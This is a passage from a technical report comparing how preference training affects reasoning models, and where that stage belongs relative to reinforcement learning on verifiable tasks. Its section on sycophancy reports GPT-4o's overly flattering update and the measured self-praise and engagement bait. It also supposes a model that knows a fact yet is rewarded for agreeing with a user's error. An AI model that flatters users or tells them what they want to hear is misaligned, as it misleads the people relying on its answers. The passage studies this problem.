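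SFT badly damaged both models' reasoning. To keep a non-reasoning mode in the 8B model, Cheng and colleagues had removed the trace from a quarter of its SFT examples, and the model learned to leave the trace empty, which it did in 64.5% of its attempts on 60,850 test prompts. The 30B model usually reasoned but often failed to stop. It would reach the right answer, write the Cantonese for "but wait", and repeat itself until it hit the 16,384-token limit.

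For DPO, each SFT model wrote four answers per prompt, and a judge model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored them. A formula then combined the judge's scores with the language of the trace and the lengths of trace and reply. This produced 12,204 pairs for the 8B model and 14,679 for the 30B. The table gives average scores on HKCanto-Eval, a set of multiple-choice tests:

| Stage | 8B | 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 69.51 | 74.36 |
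| After SFT | 48.99 | 61.90 |
| After DPO | 59.18 | 64.17 |

DPO recovered about half of the 8B model's loss and a fifth of the 30B model's. The 8B model improved in every category, which fits the view that it had lost the habit of reasoning rather than its knowledge. The share of the 30B model's responses that hit the token limit fell from 24.9% to 12.5%. Nearly all of the 30B model's gain came from MMLU, a general-knowledge test in English, where its score rose by 15.9 points. Its scores in the other four categories changed by between −2.3 and +0.5 points.

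The models became worse at following instructions. The benchmark tells the model to reply with only the letter of its choice. Before SFT, 99% of answers did so, compared with 70% after SFT and 10% after DPO. In a section on Hong Kong law, 29 of the 30B model's 84 answers did not start with a letter, and its score fell from 89.3 to 77.4. The scoring program looks for the letter at the start, so some of those answers may have been right, and the scores after DPO probably understate what the models knew.

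Cheng and colleagues trace the fault to how they chose the pairs. The preferred answer had to have a longer final reply than the rejected one, and nothing rewarded following the prompt. Their own data gave reason to doubt the length rule. For each prompt, they had asked for two of the four answers to be extremely detailed. On the 8B model, the judge preferred the plain answers on 54% of prompts and the detailed ones on 20%, with the rest tied.

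RLVR later raised the 30B model's average to 73.16, within 1.2 points of its level before SFT, so DPO had recovered only part of the loss before reinforcement learning. HKCanto-Eval is multiple-choice, so it can't show whether either model became better to talk to.

### OpenThinker2-7B: a small gain in chat

A more direct test of whether preference training can improve the conversation of a model trained on reasoning traces comes from Bhaskar and colleagues. They trained OpenThinker2-7B on chat requests with a reward model, letting it reason before each reply. They used the same method on two Qwen2.5-7B models, the base version and Alibaba's chat version, after a short warm-up that taught both to plan before answering.

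| Model | Stage | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard 2.0 | Creative Writing v3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker2-7B | before | 15.8 | 47.7 | 17.5 | 68.4 | 37.4 |
| | after | 21.7 | 52.7 | 18.7 | 68.8 | 40.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | before | 12.0 | 33.9 | 10.6 | 69.5 | 31.5 |
| | after | 31.0 | 54.0 | 19.1 | 65.7 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | before | 18.7 | 33.7 | 10.9 | 71.0 | 33.6 |
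| | after | 46.3 | 50.5 | 20.8 | 75.6 | 48.3 |

OpenThinker2 started with the highest average and gained the least, 3.1 points against 10.9 for the base model and 14.7 for the chat model. It improved on all four tests, so the training helped. It fell short mainly on WildBench, where it finished almost 25 points behind the chat model, though it finished slightly ahead of that model on AlpacaEval.

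Earlier training as a chat model can't be the whole explanation, because the version built on the base model also overtook OpenThinker2. OpenThinker2's extensive training on mathematics and code traces may have instilled habits that a short run on chat prompts could not change. Or the warm-up, which covered a wide range of requests, may have given the other two models a better starting point. Giving OpenThinker2 the same warm-up first would test this. If its gains stayed small, the earlier training on traces would be the more likely cause.

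### Longer answers and flattery

Longer output is the side effect of preference training with the best evidence in reasoning models, but it depends heavily on which answers the developer marks as preferred. DeepDistill's preferred answers were longer on average than the rejected ones, and its output grew. CantoneseLLM required preferred replies to be longer, and its models stopped giving one-letter answers. EXAONE 4.0 uses the same kind of training to shorten answers, by preferring the shortest correct one.

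Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them rather than answer accurately, is a less visible drawback. If a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a rater who believes it too may prefer a reply that agrees. A reward model trained on such judgments then rewards the same error. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its chat model GPT-4o that had made it excessively flattering, and partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

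None of the before-and-after comparisons above includes a test for sycophancy. The closest evidence on reasoning models is the rise in self-praise and engagement bait that Bhaskar and colleagues measured, but a reply can have both and still be accurate. Where a reward model sees only the reply, a model could work out in its trace that Australia's capital is Canberra and still be rewarded for agreeing with a user who thinks otherwise. To test whether preference training makes sycophancy more common in reasoning models, researchers could ask a model the same factual questions before and after the stage, with and without a user's mistaken opinion attached.

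### Confident errors

Post-training may also make models more confident in their wrong answers. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five base models and their finished chat versions 22,267 trivia questions. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities (SimPER's $\bar p$) was at least 0.95. The last two columns, calculated from their counts, show the share of confident answers that were wrong.

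| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, finished | Share wrong, base | Share wrong, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common. Part of that rise occurred because the finished models gave more confident answers overall, including 1.7 to 3.6 times as many correct ones. The shares in the last two columns are a fairer measure, and they still show a serious decline in reliability. A program that trusted any answer above the 0.95 threshold would be wrong about one time in 30 with the base models, but between one time in nine and one in four with the finished ones.

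The exact multiples are uncertain because the counts vary between the study's experiments. Qwen3-8B's confident errors rise from 50 to 1,768 in the main comparison, but only from 92 to 924 in a second one that tests the effect of chat formatting. Even when Huang and colleagues removed the chat formatting, the finished models made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models.

Sampling several answers to the same question doesn't expose most of these errors. When Huang and colleagues drew ten more answers to each question that a finished model had got confidently wrong, the model repeated the same false answer in 68% of cases. Prompting the model to be careful or to correct itself also did little. The five remedies they tried without retraining removed at most about 8% of confident errors.

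These comparisons alone don't show that preference training is the cause, since the finished models had also been through SFT. Huang and colleagues therefore followed one Llama-3.1-8B model through SFT, DPO and RLVR. They conclude that SFT narrows the model's range of likely answers, and that preference training then widens the gap between its top answer and the rest. To counter this, they capped the margin in DPO at a level that depends on the model's uncertainty. On Mistral-7B, this cut confident errors by up to 35% compared with ordinary DPO, without lowering the general reasoning scores they checked.

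Mistral's soft labels also stop the margin from growing indefinitely, so they might have a similar benefit. But where the margin stops depends on the reward model's estimate of how likely people are to prefer one reply over the other, and that estimate can be very high for a fluent falsehood.

The study's relevance to reasoning models is still indirect. The two Qwen3 models can reason at length, but comparing them with their base versions doesn't isolate the effect of a preference stage. The remedy was tested on Mistral-7B, which is not a reasoning model. A reasoning trace might help a model notice that it doesn't know an answer, or it might lead the model to a wrong one, and a preference stage that scores only the reply would not distinguish between these two effects.

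## Does preference training work better before, during or after reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks?

Mistral and LG ran preference training after reinforcement learning on checkable problems, to add or restore abilities that the earlier stage had not trained. Other developers run it first, or train on chat requests and checkable problems together. Running preference training last may weaken the model's reasoning. If it runs first, its gains may not survive the long reinforcement learning that follows. Combining both kinds of prompt in one stage leaves less training time for each.

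Finished models are poor evidence about which order of training works better, because they also differ in size, data and length of training. One small experiment tested both orders from the same base model with the same prompts.

### The same two stages in both orders

Yin and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base in two stages. One stage used a verifier on mathematics or web questions, and the other used a reward model on chat requests. Each stage lasted 15 passes through the prompts, the same as a single earlier run, and the second started from the final checkpoint of the first.

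| Training | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Chat only | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 83.2 | 14.7 | 84.8 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 80.4 | 13.2 | 80.5 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
| Web questions, then chat | 80.0 | 14.2 | 82.3 | 50.1 | 81.6 |
| Chat, then web questions | 79.6 | 12.2 | 85.4 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

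Training on mathematics and then chat is the closest match to Mistral's order. The chat stage raised the Arena-Hard score from 64.2 to 80.3, level with the model trained on chat alone. It raised the AlpacaEval score from 29.9 to 48.8, which closes only about 60% of the gap to the chat-only model. The model lost no mathematical ability. Its MATH500 score of 83.2 is the highest of any 4B model in the study, even though the chat stage had few mathematics prompts and no penalty for drifting from the earlier checkpoint.

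The two benchmarks may disagree because Arena-Hard's prompts are more technical, so a model trained on mathematics has less to catch up on. Reply length could matter too, since the AlpacaEval scores correct for it and these Arena-Hard scores do not, but Yin and colleagues give reply lengths only for models trained in a single stage. The corrected AlpacaEval score also moves unevenly during training. The chat-only model scored 45.1 after ten passes and 61.2 after fifteen, while its uncorrected win rate rose only from 58.4 to 68.8. Some of the 12-point shortfall may therefore depend on when each run stopped.

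In the reverse order, mathematics training lowered the chat model's AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2 but did not change its Arena-Hard score. Training on web questions, which cover many more subjects, barely lowered either score. Each skill tended to score slightly higher when its stage came first, with mathematics measured by MATH500 and chat by AlpacaEval. These differences of about 3 points may be chance, since two copies of another model in the study, trained with different random seeds, differed by 2 points on MATH500. The only large difference is between the two runs with web questions, where AlpacaEval was 10 points higher when chat came first. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that chat training has to come last for its gains to persist.

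The two-stage models also had twice as much training as the others. That probably doesn't explain the high MATH500 score, since the mathematics-only model had stopped improving by its tenth pass. But no chat-only model was trained for 30 passes, so we can't tell how well it would score on AlpacaEval. Both stages used PPO rather than DPO, and neither involved a reasoning trace. A preference stage might have quite different effects on a model trained for thousands of steps to write very long traces.

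### Preference training first

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA put RLHF first among the reinforcement learning stages when they trained the Nemotron-Cascade models, which reason at length. They fine-tuned 8B and 14B Qwen3 base models on a broad mixture that included reasoning traces, then ran five stages of GRPO, moving from general skills to specialised ones. The table tracks the 8B version that always reasons before replying.

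| Latest stage | Arena-Hard | IFEval | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 71.7 | 66.3 | 71.6 | 59.6 |
| RLHF | 89.9 | 45.5 | 75.1 | 70.3 |
| Instruction following | 86.3 | 83.3 | 72.3 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | 84.0 | 84.7 | 80.2 | 71.2 |
| Competitive programming | 85.4 | 83.1 | 81.8 | 74.3 |
| Software engineering | 85.8 | 83.7 | 81.4 | 74.5 |

RLHF raised the Arena-Hard score by 18.2 points. It also raised the coding score by 10.7 points, more than the four later stages combined, even though Wang and colleagues had removed all mathematics and competitive programming prompts from the RLHF stage.

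Their explanation is that RLHF made the model less repetitive and verbose. Right after SFT, small models tended to write such long reasoning traces that they left 15% to 20% of AIME problems unfinished at a limit of 32,000 tokens. During RLHF the limit was 12,000 tokens. The reward model normally scored only the final reply, but if the trace didn't end within the limit, it scored the whole unfinished text, usually low. The model therefore learned to finish its reasoning sooner, so more of its attempts produced an answer.

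If that is right, the length limit may matter as much as the human preferences. Rewarding correct answers under the same limit might have shortened the traces just as well, and NVIDIA's mathematics stage begins with a tight limit for this purpose. Shorter traces alone are also not enough to improve accuracy. The instruction-following stage cut a sister model's reasoning by another 20%, but coding accuracy fell slightly, probably because RLHF had already removed most of the useless text. A model whose traces were already concise would presumably gain less from this order.

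Wang and colleagues tried the opposite order early on, training on mathematics and code before RLHF. They report that mathematics training went better and needed fewer steps when it started from a model that had been through RLHF. They give no scores for the opposite order, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was.

But the early preference stage lowered the IFEval score by 20.8 points, because the reward model rewarded qualities that people like even where they conflicted with a literal instruction. The next stage more than recovered this loss, but it put the chat gains at risk. If a prompt asks for a summary in under 300 words, a program that checks only the word count gives full marks to a terrible 200-word summary. In early experiments, training on such a check alone lowered the Arena-Hard score.

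For the models that always reason, the solution was a reward that combines the check with the reward model:

$$r_i=\begin{cases}1+\sigma(\hat R_i) & \text{if answer } i \text{ meets every constraint}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\hat R_i$ is the reward model's score for the answer, standardised within the group as in GRPO, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in DPO, with values between 0 and 1. Suppose two of four summaries keep to the word limit, and their standardised scores are +1 and −1. Their rewards are 1.73 and 1.27. The other two get zero, however well written they are. A reward based only on word count would have been the same for the first two, so training would not have favoured the better one.

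With this reward, the 8B model's Arena-Hard score fell 3.6 points in the instruction-following stage and another 2.3 in the mathematics stage, then rose 1.8 over the two coding stages. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the changes during mathematics training to ordinary variation between evaluations. Such variation could easily explain a 2.3-point drop on 500 prompts, but all three of their models scored lower after this stage, which hints at a small real loss.

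### How much of an early chat gain survives?

The Allen Institute for AI has also put preference training before reinforcement learning, initially in a family of models that do not reason at length. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name RLVR, describes training with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. DPO raised the 8B model's AlpacaEval score from 12.4 to 33.5, and RLVR added one more point. DPO also produced most of the improvement in mathematics, raising the MATH score from 31.5 to 42.0, and RLVR then raised it to 43.7.

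When verifiable training comes last, it can restore the skills it rewards if preference training has damaged them. In the largest Tülu model (405B), DPO lowered the MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9, and RLVR then raised it to 67.3. But verifiable training can't be relied on to repair other damage. The 8B model's average on safety tests fell from 93.1 to 87.2 with DPO and to 85.5 after RLVR.

The Institute kept the order for its Olmo 3 reasoning models but used DPO for a different purpose. More SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B, a strong reasoning model, made Olmo worse. *Olmo 3* describes how the developers instead paired each of those answers with a much worse one from Qwen3 0.6B and trained the model to prefer the better answer. They call this delta learning because it relies on the difference in quality within a pair. It raised the 7B model's AIME 2025 score from 57.6 to 62.7 and one of its coding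 scores from 67.8 to 75.1. Chat also improved, partly as a by-product of learning to prefer a more capable model's output, since no person or reward model had ranked the individual answers.

The last column of the next table shows the share of each chat gain from preference training that remained at the end of the reinforcement learning that followed, calculated from the published scores. For the 14B Nemotron-Cascade model, the paper reports a gain of 19.2 points after RLHF, but the difference between its published scores is 16.2.

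| Model | Chat test | Before preference stage | After it | After later stages | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | all |
| Tülu 3 70B | AlpacaEval 2 | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 | all |
| Olmo 3 7B | AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | all |
| Qwen3-4B, chat then mathematics | AlpacaEval 2 | 4.3 | 61.2 | 52.2 | 84% |
| Nemotron-Cascade 14B | Arena-Hard | 76.9 | 93.1 | 89.5 | 78% |
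| Nemotron-Cascade 8B | Arena-Hard | 71.7 | 89.9 | 85.8 | 77% |
| Olmo 3 32B, 750 steps | AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 54% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, 2,300 steps | AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 | none |

In most cases the model kept at least three-quarters of its chat gain, more than one would expect if reinforcement learning simply overwrote conversational ability. Tülu kept all of its gain, but this is weaker evidence because its RLVR stage changed most scores very little and so had little chance to do harm. Only the 32B Olmo model lost its entire gain, and the loss was gradual enough that regular chat tests during training would detect it early. As the two Olmo rows show, stopping 1,550 steps earlier would have preserved some of the chat gain but left the AIME 2025 score more than 5 points lower.

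### Rewarding reasoning on chat requests

The third option is to train conversation and reasoning together. For a reasoning model, that requires some way of rewarding a trace that ends in an email or a meal plan. Bhaskar and colleagues call theirs reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT). The model writes a trace $z$ and a reply $y$, as in RLVR, and a reward model scores the reply, as in RLHF:

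$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;(z,y)\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(y,x)\,\big]$$

They trained mostly with GRPO on about 7,500 requests from real chatbot conversations, sampling eight outputs for each. The reward model normally scored only the reply. When they let it score the trace too, one model's average over seven tests dropped from 42.1 to 36.4, and its Arena-Hard score dropped from 15.9 to 9.2. This supports Mistral's decision to remove traces before comparing replies.

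Each model has a counterpart that went through the same training without reasoning traces, to test whether the reasoning itself helped. The table shows average scores over WildBench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard 2.0. In the last two rows, the base models went straight to reinforcement learning, with only a prompt to specify the format.

| Starting model | Before RL, no trace | Before RL, with trace | After RL, no trace | After RL, with trace |
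|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 | 11.5 | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 | 18.8 | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.5 | 19.4 | 35.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.1 | 21.1 | 31.8 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no SFT | −28.4 | −28.7 | 9.8 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no SFT | −19.8 | −20.8 | 23.5 | 29.0 |

After training, the version with a trace led in all six pairs, by 3 to 8 points. In the first two rows, it already led after SFT, by 4.4 and 6.8 points, and the lead shrank during reinforcement learning. The other four pairs are stronger evidence because reinforcement learning widened or created the lead.

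Human raters agreed, though the test was small. In the blind ranking of 50 sets of replies, they preferred the reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B to its non-reasoning counterpart on 62% of prompts, and to the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 60%. However, the reasoning versions were no better at mathematics overall, and in three of the first four pairs they did worse on a test of general knowledge.

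The optimiser made a large difference. With reasoning traces, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached a chat average of 44.0 with GRPO and 42.7 with PPO, but only 30.1 with DPO. The DPO pairs all came from the starting model, so they probably became less representative of the model's outputs as training changed it. Mistral's online version of DPO avoids this problem.

RLMT shows that a reasoning trace and good conversation are compatible when the reward covers the reply. However, its traces are short plans, averaging about 260 tokens in one of the trained models, whereas a competition problem can take tens of thousands. When the researchers cut that model's traces off before 128 tokens, its chat average fell from 35.4 to 27.2, and pushing them past 512 raised the average only to 37.5. These results don't establish whether a model can learn to write a brief plan for an email and a very long trace for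 a proof in the same stage. OpenThinker2, which had learned from long mathematics and code traces, gained much less from RLMT than the other models.

### Mixing chat and mathematics in one stage

Bhaskar and colleagues also tried RLMT and RLVR together, alternating between batches of chat requests and batches of mathematics problems. Every run lasted 120 steps, so the mixed run had half as much of each as the runs on a single domain. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B with a trace:

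| Prompts | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (after SFT) | 18.8 | 29.7 | −1.6 |
| Chat only | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |
| Half chat, half mathematics | 24.0 | 39.0 | 33.2 |
| Mathematics only | 24.7 | 28.5 | −1.8 |

The mixed model got nearly all of the available gain in mathematics, most of the gain on WildBench, and less than half of the gain on AlpacaEval. Having fewer chat requests explains some of the AlpacaEval shortfall, but apparently not all of it. A model trained only on 4,000 chat requests, about as many as the mixed run used, scored 48.5 on AlpacaEval and 37.4 on WildBench, so the mathematics batches seem to have held back the chat training somewhat.

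Yin and colleagues' mixed runs don't show the same interference. They trained a model on half mathematics prompts, scored by a verifier, and half chat prompts, scored by a reward model. It reached 81.0 on MATH500 and 46.5 on AlpacaEval. A model trained only on 3,000 chat prompts, slightly more chat prompts than the mixed run contained, scored 46.4 on AlpacaEval. Adding mathematics seems harmless here, and the mixed model's gap to the 61.2 scored by a chat-only model with more chat data is about what one would expect from the difference in chat data.

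They also ran the mixture with the reward model scoring both halves. The AlpacaEval score rose to 54.0, Arena-Hard stayed the same, and MATH500 fell to 78.6. Using the verifier thus seems to improve mathematics a little and weaken conversation somewhat, although the 2.4-point difference in mathematics is only slightly larger than the 2-point difference between two seeds.

Mixing two rewards creates a problem of scale that separate stages avoid. A verifier gives 0 or 1, while a reward model's scores have no fixed range, so the larger numbers can dominate the updates. Yin and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring the two scales closer together. A different divisor would have changed the balance between chat and mathematics, but they do not report trying one. The problem affects GRPO less because it standardises rewards within each group.

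A model can lose conversational skill during reinforcement learning even when the training mixture includes chat. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with a judge model scoring the chat replies. The 32B model still lost its AlpacaEval gain. Either the chat share was too small to preserve the skill, or the judge model rewarded different qualities from AlpacaEval's judge.

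Rubrics are another way to score chat in a shared or adjacent stage, with the advantage that they tell the judge what to look for in each reply. Mistral's rubric stage helped but left a gap. Bhaskar and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that another group had trained with checklists written by a language model. It averaged 32.1 over three chat tests and one creative writing test, compared with 29.8 for the original. Their own model, from the same start, went from 33.6 after its warm-up to 48.3 after training with a reward model. The two projects used different prompts and training methods, so the type of reward can't explain all of such a large difference. Still, the result is consistent with Mistral's, where comparing replies added something that a list of criteria had missed.

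### Training specialists and combining them

A developer can also train for each skill separately and merge the results, so that no skill has to survive another's training. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, describe how NVIDIA did this for a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for any one token. They used three teachers, all descended from the same SFT model:

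- the SFT model itself, for mathematics
- a copy trained with RLHF, for human preference
- a copy trained on instruction following, science questions and tool use, for those skills

The mathematics teacher was trained without reinforcement learning because the SFT model was already very strong at mathematics, and Yang and colleagues had found that some kinds of RLVR shorten a model's traces and make it worse at mathematics.

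The student model writes a response to a prompt, and the teacher for that type of prompt gives the probability it would have assigned to each token. The training signal for token $t$ is

$$a_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)-\log\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)$$

where both probabilities depend on the prompt and the text so far. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the signal is +0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives 0.1 and the student 0.4, the signal is −1.39. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it can't separate a good opening from a bad ending in the way this does. And because the student learns from its own text, the method should cause less forgetting than copying a teacher's answers.

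In 52 steps, distillation raised the score on Arena-Hard 2.0's hard prompts from 71.5 to 85.5 and on its creative-writing prompts from 40.6 to 71.0. Ordinary RLHF from the same checkpoint took 160 steps to reach 80.7 on the hard prompts and 71.2 on creative writing. The comparison favours distillation because it leaves out the training of the teachers, one of which had itself been through RLHF. NVIDIA still followed distillation with about 30 more steps of RLHF, and then with reinforcement learning on long documents, code and software engineering.

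### Why one developer reversed its own order

The first Nemotron-Cascade model went through RLHF before instruction-following training. The second reversed this order, starting reinforcement learning with instruction following and running RLHF later. Yang and colleagues explain that instruction-following training can lower Arena-Hard scores, whereas their new RLHF stage has a negligible effect on instruction following. For the first model, RLHF had lowered the IFEval score by more than 20 points, and placing it after instruction-following training had given much worse results.

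The RLHF stage changed a great deal between the two models. For the first, it ran for about 800 steps with no penalty for drift, and the reward model produced only a score. For the second, it ran for about 30 steps with a penalty, and the reward model reasoned about the strengths and weaknesses of two replies before scoring them. A shorter stage with a drift penalty and a better reward model can safely come later, because it changes less of what the model has already learned. Even then, when NVIDIA included prompts with reasoning switched off, instruction following dropped so far that the model could not fully recover its earlier gains.

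Yang and colleagues conclude that the best order depends on how a particular model behaves. Their results fit that view but can't prove it. Nemotron-Cascade 2 shares its pretrained base with Nemotron 3 Nano, which had RLHF as its last stage. The newer model scores 83.5 on Arena-Hard 2.0, against 67.7 for Nano, and is also ahead on IFBench and AIME 2025. But its SFT data, prompts and number of stages are different too, so the order may have had little to do with the higher scores. A high Arena-Hard score is also weak evidence of how well a model handles longer conversations. On Scale AI's Multi-Challenge, which tests multi-turn conversation, Nemotron-Cascade 2 scores 45.3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scores 60.0, although the Qwen model is 18 points behind on Arena-Hard.

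Preference training seems better placed before reinforcement learning if the model rambles after SFT, because it can improve reasoning as well as chat. If a long run of reinforcement learning then erodes the chat gains, a short preference stage at the end is a reasonable way to restore them. LG has used preference training both before and after reinforcement learning in EXAONE 4.5. There is less reason to put preference training first when the SFT model is already concise. A proper test would compare all three arrangements on one reasoning model, with the same prompts, the same total training and a full-length reinforcement learning stage. Yin and colleagues come closest to this, but their 4B model does not reason at length.
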